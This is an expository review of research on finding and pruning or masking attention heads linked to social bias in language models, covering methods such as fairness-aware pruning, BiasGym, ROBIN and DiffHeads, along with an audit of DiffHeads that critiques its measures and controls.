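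BERT-base had a SEAT score of 1.35, and 45 of its 144 heads had positive scores. Most head scores were close to zero, and a few were much higher than the rest. GPT-2 small had a SEAT score of 0.35 and more heads with strongly negative scores. Llama 2 7B scored 0.27 and its chat version 0.18. Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute the chat version's lower score to training on human feedback. The chat version also had fewer heads with large positive scores. Yang and colleagues did not report removing any heads from the Llama models.

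### Swapping "women" for "men"

A positive slope shows only that a head affects SEAT. To check whether these heads respond to stereotypes in real sentences, Yang and colleagues took 500 sentences from a Reddit forum, each with one gendered word and one matching stereotype, such as "women are emotional". They swapped the gendered word to get "men are emotional" and measured the attention from the stereotyped word to the gendered word in each version.

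In one example, a biased BERT head gave "women" a normalized attention score of 0.0167 from "emotional", and "men" only 0.0073. The averages went the same way:

| Model and stereotype | Heads with positive scores | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | t = 3.18, p < 0.001 | t = −1.48, p = 0.93 |
| GPT-2, gender | t = 2.90, p < 0.005 | t = 0.21, p = 0.42 |
| BERT, race | t = 2.32, p < 0.05 | t = −0.11, p = 0.54 |

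A positive t means more attention in the stereotyped version. The racial test uses only three pairs of group terms and ten stereotyped words, compared with 222 pairs and 84 words for gender.

Comparing a head's attention between two sentences is better than measuring it in one, because a head that links any gendered word to its context may just be doing coreference. But a head could attend more to "women" than to "men" whatever the other word is. Manna and colleagues found that heads in translation models generally attended more to "she" than to "he". If most of the Reddit sentences are about women, such a head would pass this test without encoding any stereotype. Repeating the swap with neutral words, as in "women are here", would rule this out. The test also measures only where heads attend, so it can't show that they make the model's output more stereotyped.

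### Selecting and testing with the same measure

Yang and colleagues next removed heads from BERT by setting their masks to zero. To measure how much this harmed the model's predictions, they hid one token at a time and computed pseudo-perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the hidden tokens.

| Heads removed from BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
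| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest (most negative) scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing the top three heads lowered SEAT by about 10% and barely harmed the model, with results on the GLUE language-understanding tasks hardly changing. Removing the other 42 as well made the model much worse without lowering SEAT any further. The three heads with the most negative scores seem to counteract the association slightly, since SEAT rose when they were removed. Yang and colleagues suggest that amplifying such heads might reduce bias, but they did not test this.

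This experiment is circular. The heads were chosen because their slopes predicted that removing them would lower SEAT, and removing them did lower it. This confirms that the slope is a usable approximation of the effect of removing a head, but the result would be the same if SEAT had nothing to do with stereotypes.

Yang and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the test with a measure based on BERT's predictions instead of its vectors. They give BERT a sentence with a blank, such as "___ is emotional", and compare the probability of "she" with its probability when "emotional" is blank too. The score is the difference between the results for "she" and "he":

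$$\log \frac{p(\text{she} \mid \text{emotional})}{p(\text{she})} - \log \frac{p(\text{he} \mid \text{emotional})}{p(\text{he})}.$$

If "emotional" raises the probability of "she" from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers that of "he" from 0.5 to 0.4, the score is 0.41 + 0.22 = 0.63. They ran three tests of this kind, each of which asks whether BERT associates women more with the second topic than with the first:

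| Biased heads removed | Career / family | Mathematics / arts | Science / arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

They read this as confirmation that the heads encode stereotypes, but the evidence is weaker than that. The association between women and the arts fell in both tests, but at different points, and the career test score barely changed before ending higher than it began. They did not compare against random heads on this measure, and the smallest set they tested had ten heads, so they did not check the three-head result.

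### Pruning without losing the language

SEAT looks at internal vectors, which don't always reflect how biased a model is in use. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, measured the text that models write. They used prompts from HolisticBias, a large collection that mentions many social groups in the same contexts, as in "I'm a trans girl". A classifier rates how toxic each continuation is, from 0 to 1. If $T_g$ is the toxicity for group $g$ and $\bar T$ is the average over groups, then, slightly simplified,

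$$\text{bias} = \sum_g \left| \bar T - T_g \right|.$$

With two groups at 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

They removed each head in turn and recorded the change in this number and in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They then protected the heads whose removal raised perplexity most (the top 30% in five of the six models and 60% in the other) and pruned from the rest in order of their effect on bias. Pruning up to a fifth of the heads reduced gender bias by between 8% in Llama 2 7B and 39.5% in the smaller of two GPT-Neo models. Pruning by bias alone often lowered bias further but frequently raised perplexity to unacceptable levels.

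This method scores heads one at a time, so it ignores how they interact. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, therefore searched over whole sets of heads. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible sets, and measuring the model's bias and perplexity with one set pruned takes about 13 minutes.

Dasu and colleagues solved this by testing about 27,000 random sets of heads and training two small neural networks to predict the results for any other set. This took about 1,900 hours of GPU time for Llama 2, but the small networks can then evaluate almost 3,000 sets a second. The search uses simulated annealing. It adds or drops one head at a time and always keeps a change that lowers a weighted sum of predicted bias and predicted perplexity. If a change raises the sum by $\Delta E$, the search still keeps it with probability $e^{-\Delta E / T}$. The temperature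 $T$ falls over time, so the search explores widely at first and accepts fewer such changes later. At the end, they prune the best set from the real model and measure it again.

They compared this with the earlier method and with random pruning of up to 20% of heads, for which they report the best result they saw. Each cell gives gender bias, then perplexity:

| Model | Intact | Zayed and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues | Random |
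|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.168 / 54,336,832 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
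| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.377 / 9.5 |

Searching over sets of heads beat scoring heads individually on both measures in four of the six models. In GPT-2, however, the search cut bias by 37%, Zayed and colleagues' method by 33%, and the best random set by 27%, so most of the improvement did not require finding particular heads. In the three larger models, pruning the selected heads worked much better than pruning random ones.

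### Why damaged text can look fair

The model with the lowest bias in the table, 0.168, has a perplexity of 54 million. Assigning equal probability to each of GPT-Neo's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so this model predicts text far worse than uniform guessing. Its bias is low because a toxicity classifier gives gibberish low toxicity scores, whichever group the prompt mentions. Dasu and colleagues note that meaningless text "has a low bias by default". When their search minimised bias alone, it found a set of heads that gave the same GPT-Neo model a bias of 0.196 and a perplexity of 20 million.

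Milder damage can have the same effect. In one of Zayed and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 without its most "biased" heads continued a prompt about a demisexual boy with a rambling sentence that ended "to put one of the things out for me", which the classifier scored 0.01 for toxicity. When they pruned for perplexity alone, the continuation contained an obscenity and scored 0.99.

The formula has a related weakness. If pruning halves the toxicity of all the model's text, the scores for the two groups fall from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.4, and the bias falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The lower toxicity is an improvement, but the model still doesn't treat the groups equally, because its text about one is a third more toxic than its text about the other.

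Reporting perplexity alongside bias shows when pruning has ruined the model, but not how much of a moderate fall in bias comes from moderate damage. It would be better to compare the chosen heads with random sets that raise perplexity by the same amount. The table comes close to this for GPT-2, where the search found a set with lower bias and lower perplexity than the best random set. Damage alone therefore can't explain all of that set's effect on bias, but it could explain a good part of it.

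### Do the same heads matter for different groups?

Zayed and colleagues also scored every head in three small models on five kinds of bias: gender, race, nationality, sexual orientation and religion. Heads that raised one kind of bias tended to raise the others, except for religious bias, whose scores had little or slightly negative correlation with the rest. When they pruned heads to reduce gender bias, bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation also fell. Religious bias fell in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo but rose slightly in DistilGPT-2.

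They also listed the 20% of GPT-2's heads that contributed most to each bias. One head was on all five lists, another was on four, and many were on two or three. Most of this overlap could be due to chance. If the five lists were independent, we would expect about one head on exactly four lists, seven on three and thirty on two. Only the head on all five lists stands out, since we would expect about 0.05 such heads. The correlations are better evidence than these lists that the biases share heads.

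Dasu and colleagues found the same spillover in all six of their models. Pruning for gender lowered racial bias in GPT-2 from 0.518 to 0.357, for example, and bias about nationality, sexual orientation and age fell in every model. They did not test religion, which was the only exception in the earlier study.

The same toxicity classifier measures all of these biases. A head that raises them together could therefore encode prejudice in general, but it could also make the model more toxic about everyone, or merely more coherent. Neither study separates these explanations. A direct test would check whether a head still affects bias against several groups when overall toxicity stays constant.

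### Injecting a stereotype to find its heads

Stereotypes in current models are often too subtle to trace easily, so *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) adds a strong one. It gives the model a new token for a fictional country and trains only that token's vectors on 500 short paragraphs with a single theme, such as that people from the country are always late. The other four themes are bad driving, heavy drinking, spicy food and skill at mathematics.

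The researchers then ask about 100 questions, such as how people from this country drive. They calculate how much each head's output directly raises the logit of the stereotyped answer compared with a neutral one. They remove the highest-scoring heads, around 30 in the main experiments, and test the model on prompts about real countries. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rates each answer from 0 to 3 for how stereotyped it is. In a check with human raters, its ratings agreed with 88% of their clear preferences between two answers.

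The headline results combine removing heads with a prompt that tells the model to avoid stereotypes. Another experiment, without that prompt, removed only 12 heads that the method had found with the injected token but not without it, and compared them with 12 random heads:

| Model | Intact | 12 random heads removed | 12 selected heads removed | Prompt only | Prompt, and full set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
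| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

The prompt accounts for most of the total improvement in both Llama models and in Qwen. Random heads also lowered the ratings in every model, by 30% to 77% as much as the selected heads did. The selected heads had a larger effect in all five models, which many studies of bias heads can't show. But Islam and colleagues don't report matching the random heads by layer or repeating the random draw, and the margin in Llama 3.1 8B is small.

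Injecting the stereotype helped less than the method's design might suggest. With the prompt in place, heads found without injection gave an average rating of 0.58 across the five models, compared with 0.51 for heads found with injection. Most of that difference comes from Llama 3.2 3B, mainly from the stereotype about spicy food.

Patching gives better evidence that the heads can carry a stereotype. Islam and colleagues copied the outputs of 30 heads from runs with the injected token into the original Llama 3.2 3B, and its average rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82, close to the injected model's 2.00. This shows that the heads can transmit a strong association that training has just added, but they may not be the main route for the weaker associations the model already had.

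Removing the heads lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to five percentage points, though Mistral's score didn't drop. It also made Gemma's and Mistral's writing repetitive, which MMLU can't detect. To compensate, the researchers made the two models' word choice more random when generating text.

### Removing only part of a head

All of these methods silence a head completely, along with anything else it does. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, proposes a method called ROBIN that removes only a small part of each head's output. It compares the output on WinoBias sentences with "he" and with "she", finds the four directions $V_h$ in which the two differ most, and subtracts whatever lies along them:

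$$x_h' = x_h - V_h^{\top} V_h\, x_h.$$

The head keeps the rest of its output, which in these models is 60 of 64 dimensions. Jahan measures bias as the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. The table compares ROBIN with setting heads to zero, with 20 heads changed in each case. Each cell gives the pronoun gap, then perplexity (or pseudo-perplexity for the two BERT models):

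| Model | Intact | Heads set to zero | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 / 13.6 | 2.2 / 25.2 | 2.5 / 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 / 12.1 | 20.7 / 13.4 | 19.1 / 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 / 126.2 | 4.5 / 311.9 | 7.0 / 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 / 71.4 | 10.5 / 96.3 | 9.8 / 75.6 |

The two methods pick mostly the same heads, so the difference comes from what each does to those heads. Removing a few directions clearly does less damage than removing whole heads, and in three of the models it narrows the gap about as much.

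It is less clear whether the gap measures bias. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20, the gap is 40 points. If damage to the model lowers these to 0.15 and 0.05, the gap falls to 10 points, although "he" is still three times as likely as "she". ROBIN removes the directions that distinguish the pronouns, so it could easily make both less likely. Jahan doesn't report the probabilities themselves.

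The ranking of heads has a similar problem. It measures how sensitive the error in predicting the pronoun is to each head's attention weights, averaged over both versions of a sentence. It doesn't compare the two versions, so a head could rank highly because it helps with pronouns in general. Such a head might help the model use "he" for a king. If pruning the head removed that ability, perplexity on Wikipedia text would barely change.

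Jahan presents the work as a pilot and acknowledges that it uses the same WinoBias pairs to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. The work also includes no comparison with random heads. On StereoSet, a separate benchmark, the overall scores moved slightly further from neutral in all four models.

### StereoSet and a nearly null result

StereoSet gives a model a context and three ways to continue it. After "The Hispanic is usually", for example, the stereotyped word is "dirty", the anti-stereotyped word is "clean" and the unrelated word is "paper". The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is neutral. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one. A third score combines them:

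$$\text{iCAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\; 100 - \text{SS})}{50}.$$

The second score matters because a model that chose at random would get a perfect SS of 50. Its LMS would also be about 50, so its iCAT would be only 50 out of 100.

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, used StereoSet to look for stereotypes in the heads of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. A probe trained on the heads' outputs distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences with about 73% accuracy in GPT-2 and 80% in Llama. D'Souza estimated each head's contribution to the probe with Shapley values, which average the accuracy a head adds across different combinations of other heads. D'Souza used the same method to find the most useful individual numbers within the top tenth of heads. Removing about 5% of these numbers lowered the probe's accuracy to chance.

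Removing the top-ranked numbers from the models themselves had little effect on either score. The average SS went from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama, while LMS fell by less than 0.2 points in both. D'Souza suggests that the information is redundant and can bypass the missing parts through the residual stream.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detected individual words rather than stereotypes. A probe on GPT-2's initial embeddings, before any head has run, was also 73% accurate. It may have learned that words like "dirty" tend to appear in the stereotyped sentences, which is weak evidence of how GPT-2 links those words to a group. This is another case of information that a probe can decode but the model may not use.

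Pruning the *BiasGym* heads, which Islam and colleagues chose for their direct effect on the output, changed StereoSet scores much more. The SS for gender fell from 75.3 to 53.2 in the base version of Llama 3 8B and from 69.8 to 51.8 in Mistral 7B. They selected the heads on one part of StereoSet and tested them on another, so the result isn't circular, unlike that of the first SEAT test. But they report neither LMS nor a random-head comparison for this experiment, and pruning that damaged the model's general language ability would also have moved SS towards 50.

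## Heads selected by fair and unfair answers, and an audit of the method

DiffHeads scores heads on a model's own answers to loaded questions, whereas the pruning methods in the previous section mostly use word lists, prepared sentences or the toxicity of a continuation. One such question is "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, sort the answers into fair and unfair, find heads that score high only on the unfair ones, and remove them. They report that this cuts unfair answers by about half.

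Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited the method on the same two models and could not reproduce this result. Alam also found that the method can't distinguish a head that encodes bias from one that helps the model name a group.

### How DiffHeads selects heads

Han and colleagues collected 2,516 questions that force a choice between two social groups. Gender, race and age each have 500 questions, while health and occupation have only 13 each. They asked every question with two prompts, one telling the model to answer directly without reasoning and the other adding "Let's think step by step" (chain-of-thought prompting). Across eight models, an average of 51.8% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 9.4% of answers after reasoning.

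Another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged the answers. Its instructions define an answer as fair if it refuses to choose or gives a fair explanation, and as unfair if it picks one group or contains unfair content. In one example, an answer cited research that women are more likely to take on caregiving roles, and the judge labelled it unfair because it favoured one of the two groups. "Unfair" therefore mostly means the answer picked a side, whether or not it contained anything prejudiced.

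Han and colleagues suspected that certain heads produce biased direct answers but stay dormant when the model reasons first. To find them, they score how much each head contributes to the answer that the model writes. In the notation used earlier, the score for one answer is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \max\big(0,\; \text{head}_h(r) \cdot \bar v\big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the set of token positions in the answer, $\text{head}_h(r)$ is what the head writes at position $r$, and $\bar v$ is a reference direction, the average of vectors from the answer itself. If a head's outputs at three positions have dot products of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5 with the reference direction, its score is (0.36 + 0.04 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. A head scores high if it often writes in the direction that the answer is already taking.

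The method calculates the scores separately for fair and unfair answers and standardises them within each layer. It classes heads in the top $k$ for unfair answers but not for fair ones as bias heads, and sets their output to zero whenever the model runs. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that the judge called unfair. In the two-turn version, the user asks the question first and names the groups in a second message.

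| Model | Version | Intact | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| | Two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | One turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| | Two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

Han and colleagues describe the loss in the models' other abilities as minimal, which is fair for writing code, where scores hardly changed. But Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% on school mathematics and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge. Qwen lost about two percentage points on each.

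The evidence that these heads are dormant during reasoning is weak. In a separate experiment on Qwen, Han and colleagues masked bias heads in the last layer and measured the absolute change in unfairness, which was up to 18 points for direct answers and up to 60 points for answers after reasoning. If the heads were dormant during reasoning, masking them should have affected those answers less than the direct ones. An absolute change also doesn't show whether unfairness rose or fell. The paper's text describes both changes as increases, but we would expect masking heads that cause bias to reduce unfairness.

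### A correlation of −0.95 with length

Alam used smaller question sets, with 60 questions for selecting heads and 80 for testing them, and replaced the judge model with written rules. An answer counts as unfair if it commits to one group and as fair if it declines or hedges. The original paper omits the value of $k$ and the exact method for computing the reference direction. Alam set $k$ to 20, which yielded ten bias heads per model, and tried two reference directions, one from the model's final layer and one from the same layer as the head.

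The results confirmed the difference between the two prompts. In Qwen, 80.0% of direct answers and 22.5% of answers after reasoning were unfair, compared with 77.8% and 16.7% in Llama. The question was whether the head scores explain this difference.

Alam first considered answer length. A model can pick a group in one word, but it usually takes a sentence or two to decline and explain why. In the set used to select Qwen's heads, unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and fair ones 104.8. A head that is more active in short answers would therefore look like a bias head.

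To check this, Alam split the same answers into long and short, regardless of fairness, and calculated how much each head's score differed between the two groups. Across all heads, this difference correlated with the difference between unfair and fair answers at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of Qwen's top ten bias heads were also among the ten heads whose scores dropped most in long answers.

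Other checks gave similar results. The correlation hardly changed when Alam scored only the first 12 tokens of each answer and accounted for answers too short to include. It also remained strong with a prompt that pushed the model less towards unfair answers, and with direct answers alone.

### Changing the prompt to test length

All of these checks used answers in which length and fairness were closely linked. To separate them, Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with two more prompts, one requesting a detailed explanation and the other a single short sentence. This produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and correlated their score with length and with the unfair label:

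| Prompt | Labelled answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Across all 220 answers, the score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. But within individual prompts, the correlation with length ranged from clearly negative to positive, while the correlation with the label was always positive.

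Length and score can be correlated across pooled answers even if length has no effect on score. Suppose one prompt produces answers of 10 to 20 tokens that all score about 5, and another produces answers of 150 to 200 tokens that all score about 1. Longer answers then score lower overall, but length makes no difference within either prompt, so something else about the prompts could be responsible.

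Length explained only 1% of the variation in scores under the short-sentence prompt, a result Alam calls decisive. This seems too strong, because those answers varied so little in length that even a real effect would have been hard to detect. The comparison between prompts is better evidence. In a model that also included length and the label, the short-sentence prompt (about 10 tokens per answer) and the step-by-step prompt (about 384) both raised the score, while the detailed prompt (about 165) lowered it. A head that simply tracked length would not produce this order.

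The choice among the four prompts explained 64% of the variation in scores, compared with 52% for length and the label together. The prompts differ in wording, instruction position and requested format, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

Before running the test, Alam had predicted that the heads would track length and not the label. The prediction failed even though a correlation of −0.95 and several further checks supported it, which is a reason for caution about every correlation in this kind of research.

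### Unfairness or naming a group?

Within each prompt, the score rose with the unfair label, but that label is also closely associated with whether the answer names one of the groups. Ruling out length therefore doesn't establish that the heads track bias.

With the short-sentence prompt, the fairness label matched the presence or absence of a group name in 59 of 60 answers. All 47 unfair answers named a group, because an answer has to name one to count as unfair. Of the 13 fair answers, 12 named neither group and said, for example, that a trait was "not determined by gender". Length and the presence of a group name together explained 53.4% of the variation in scores, while length and the fairness label explained 55.0%. All three explained 55.8%, so adding the label to length and group naming explained only 2.4 percentage points more.

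Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Different explanations predict the same data, so no analysis of those data can show which is correct, even with thousands more questions of the same kind.

For example, a head might copy "men" from the question into the answer, much as the token induction heads described earlier copy random words. DiffHeads could select this head because it would score high on answers that pick a group and low on answers that name neither. But the head would do the same with a question about tea and coffee. Such harmless choices would make a good control, because a head that scores just as high when the model picks tea has no special connection to social bias.

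Alam recommends changing how researchers obtain the answers, for instance by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers instead of letting the model write freely. Minimal pairs avoid differences in length, but if two sentences differ only in "women" and "men", a head that responds to one of those words will look the same as a head that responds to a stereotype.

Alam measured the overlap between the label and group names only for the short-sentence prompt. Longer refusals can mention both groups, so the overlap may be weaker in the answers that Han and colleagues used. However, their judge's instructions also make picking a group the main sign of unfairness.

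DiffHeads also uses the same judge to select the heads and to measure the result, so the evaluation is circular even on new questions. If masking changes the form of the answers in a way that the judge rates as fairer, measured unfairness will fall even if the content is just as unfair.

### Masking the selected heads

A method can reduce bias even if nobody knows exactly what its scores measure, so Alam also masked the selected heads and tested the models on 80 new questions. The masking code set each head's output to zero before the output matrix, which avoids the fault that Huang found in another implementation. Alam still had to discard two runs in which the masks had silently switched off, because the results looked as if masking had no effect.

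| Model | Layer of the reference direction | Unfair, intact | Unfair, masked | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| | Same layer as the head | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same layer as the head | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
| | Final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

Unfairness rose by slight to substantial amounts in the first three rows, but only the second change was statistically significant. The apparent success in the last row leaves out 25 of the 80 answers, which fitted neither category. The 58.2% is 32 unfair answers out of the remaining 55. If Alam had counted the unclassifiable answers as fair, the figure would have been 40%.

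Alam attributes this apparent gain to broken text and excludes it. The masking did change the model's next-token predictions more than any other, but an automatic check for repetition and similar faults flagged only one answer. That check misses misspellings, so many answers may be damaged, but others could be hedges that the rules failed to recognise. Either way, the fall from 71% to 58% means little because almost a third of the answers are missing.

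An earlier test with 100 questions gives clearer evidence of damage. Masking a random set of heads in Qwen seemed to turn 19 unfair answers fair, but 14 of those 19 contained faults such as "People from the the north". The effect disappeared when Alam dropped all the damaged answers. As with the pruned GPT-Neo model whose gibberish scored low for toxicity, the model had scored as less biased because its writing was damaged.

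Alam also masked ten random sets of heads in each model, matched by layer to the selected heads. After Alam excluded the sets that produced too many unclassifiable answers, unfairness ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. Two of Qwen's random sets lowered unfairness by a statistically significant amount, which none of the selected sets did. Comparing the method with only one random set could make it look excellent or harmful, depending on the set.

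Han and colleagues report a spread of about two points for random masking. The spread for the intact models is roughly the same, so it probably comes from variation between repeated runs rather than from testing many different sets of heads. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which intervenes on neurons instead of heads, uses a stronger control, repeating the random selection 50 times for each kind of bias. Its chosen neurons brought stereotype scores closer to neutral than the random ones generally did.

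As a positive control, Alam masked a different set of heads. This reliably changed both models' answers, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect of that size.

The prompt affected the model's answers much more than the selected heads did. Alam's questions asked the model to play a persona that encouraged unfair answers. On 61 questions about protected groups, Qwen gave unfair answers 96.7% of the time with this persona and 18.0% without it. When the prompt kept the persona but added an instruction to be fair, the rate was 27.9%.

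The audit also disagrees with Han and colleagues about where the bias heads are. They describe a small group in the late layers, but their masking experiment examined only the last layer, so it could not show that bias is concentrated there. Alam scored every layer and found no such concentration in either model. The last four layers of Qwen contained 7% of the selectivity for unfair answers, about half of the 14% expected by chance. (With the reference direction from the final layer, they contained 15%.)

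### What the audit leaves open

Alam may have tested a different version of Han and colleagues' method. Alam guessed both the value of $k$ and the reference direction, without checking them against the original code. The choice of direction matters because the two reference directions selected sets that shared only two of ten heads. Alam also scored at most 64 tokens of each answer and stored the models' weights with four bits per number, without testing how this affects the scores.

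The improvements reported for DiffHeads are also larger than random masking could easily explain. In the audit, masking the best random sets of heads lowered unfairness by 12 points in Qwen and 11 in Llama, while DiffHeads lowered it by 21 and 29 points in the one-turn test. The comparison is rough because the questions, the judge and probably the number of heads differ.

Alam used 60 questions, against 2,516 in the original, but this limitation is less serious than it sounds. Han and colleagues used most of their questions for evaluation and selected heads from a sample of only 100. Alam's head scores were also highly consistent across different halves of the data.

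The labels are a weaker part of the audit. They matched human judgement on 87% of a sample of 120 answers, but a single author of the study did all the human labelling. The labelling rules also use only the first 250 characters of an answer, and masking the selected heads roughly doubled the length of the answers. Alam estimates that correcting for this would make the masked models look even more unfair, but the correction relies on very few examples.

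Han and colleagues' judge reads whole answers, so it may label them more accurately than Alam's rules. But even a perfectly accurate judge wouldn't separate unfairness from naming a group. A test on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, wouldn't fully separate them either, because the right answer to its ambiguous questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model could score better on those questions just by giving that answer more often.

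That might be good enough for a developer. A model that declines to answer whether men or women are more trustworthy is behaving well, whatever the masked heads normally do. But it would then be misleading to say the method had found and removed the model's bias. The failed replication is only moderate evidence against DiffHeads, since another implementation might work. The identifiability problem is harder to answer because it comes from the definition of an unfair answer, so it would remain even if the masking worked perfectly.

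### Does reasoning quiet the bias heads?

Han and colleagues' explanation holds only if step-by-step reasoning makes models fairer, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models pair each word in a list with one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia". Declining to choose is not the expected answer in this test. If a model gives Ben five of seven career words and Julia six of seven family words, its score is 5/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.57. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

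Over 15 stereotypes, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but this compared GPT-4.1 without reasoning to o3 with it, so other differences between the two models may have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score hardly changed (0.52 to 0.49), and Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at 0.46. These last two results suggest that reasoning does not make bias heads dormant in general.

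Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, studied attention heads directly. They gave five models multiple-choice questions about gender, each with a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and a correct answer such as "Not enough information". Reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers from 43% to 76% on BBQ, but only from 46% to 48% on CrowS-Pairs. The results for the Qwen models are hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting figures. For Qwen 2.5 7B on BBQ, the share of correct answers after reasoning is 97% in one table and 55% in another.

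To measure attention, they compare how much each head attends to the stereotyped word, at position $s$, and to the anti-stereotyped word, at position $t$:

$$\text{stereotype attention} = \sum_i (a_{is} + a_{it}) \log \frac{a_{is}}{a_{it}}.$$

A token that gives "dominant" an attention weight of 0.30 and "submissive" 0.10 adds 0.40 × log 3, or 0.44, to the score. With weights of 0.03 and 0.01 it would add only 0.04, so the score reflects both the imbalance between the two words and the total attention they receive.

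In three Qwen models tested on StereoSet, the scores were positive when the model chose the stereotype, negative when it chose the opposite, and close to zero when it chose neither. The largest changes occurred in a few clusters of heads. In the 7B model, these clusters were around layer 8 and in layers 14 to 17 of 28, which fits Alam's finding that bias-related heads are not concentrated in the last layers.

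Reasoning made attention to the two words more even overall, but it did not consistently reduce the clusters' activity. This gives limited support to a weaker version of Han and colleagues' idea, in which reasoning changes how these heads divide their attention without making them dormant.

However, the clusters may have little to do with stereotypes. Any head that helps a model choose an option could attend more to the chosen option, whether the question is about gender or geography. Pearman and colleagues also grouped the prompts by the model's answer and added that answer to the prompt before measuring attention, which would make such a head stand out. They did not remove any heads, so the study can't show that the clusters influence the answer. As with DiffHeads, it is difficult to separate choosing a biased answer from choosing any answer.

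Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict which type of answer the model had chosen. On StereoSet, a probe on layer 20 of the 7B model, where stereotype attention was low, was right 100% of the time without reasoning and 85% with it. But in a similar layer of the 32B model, reasoning raised the probe's accuracy from 63% to 80%. They conclude that gender bias remains in the models' internal vectors even when reasoning improves the output. However, the probes read the vector at the answer token, so they may only have detected which option the model had just picked.
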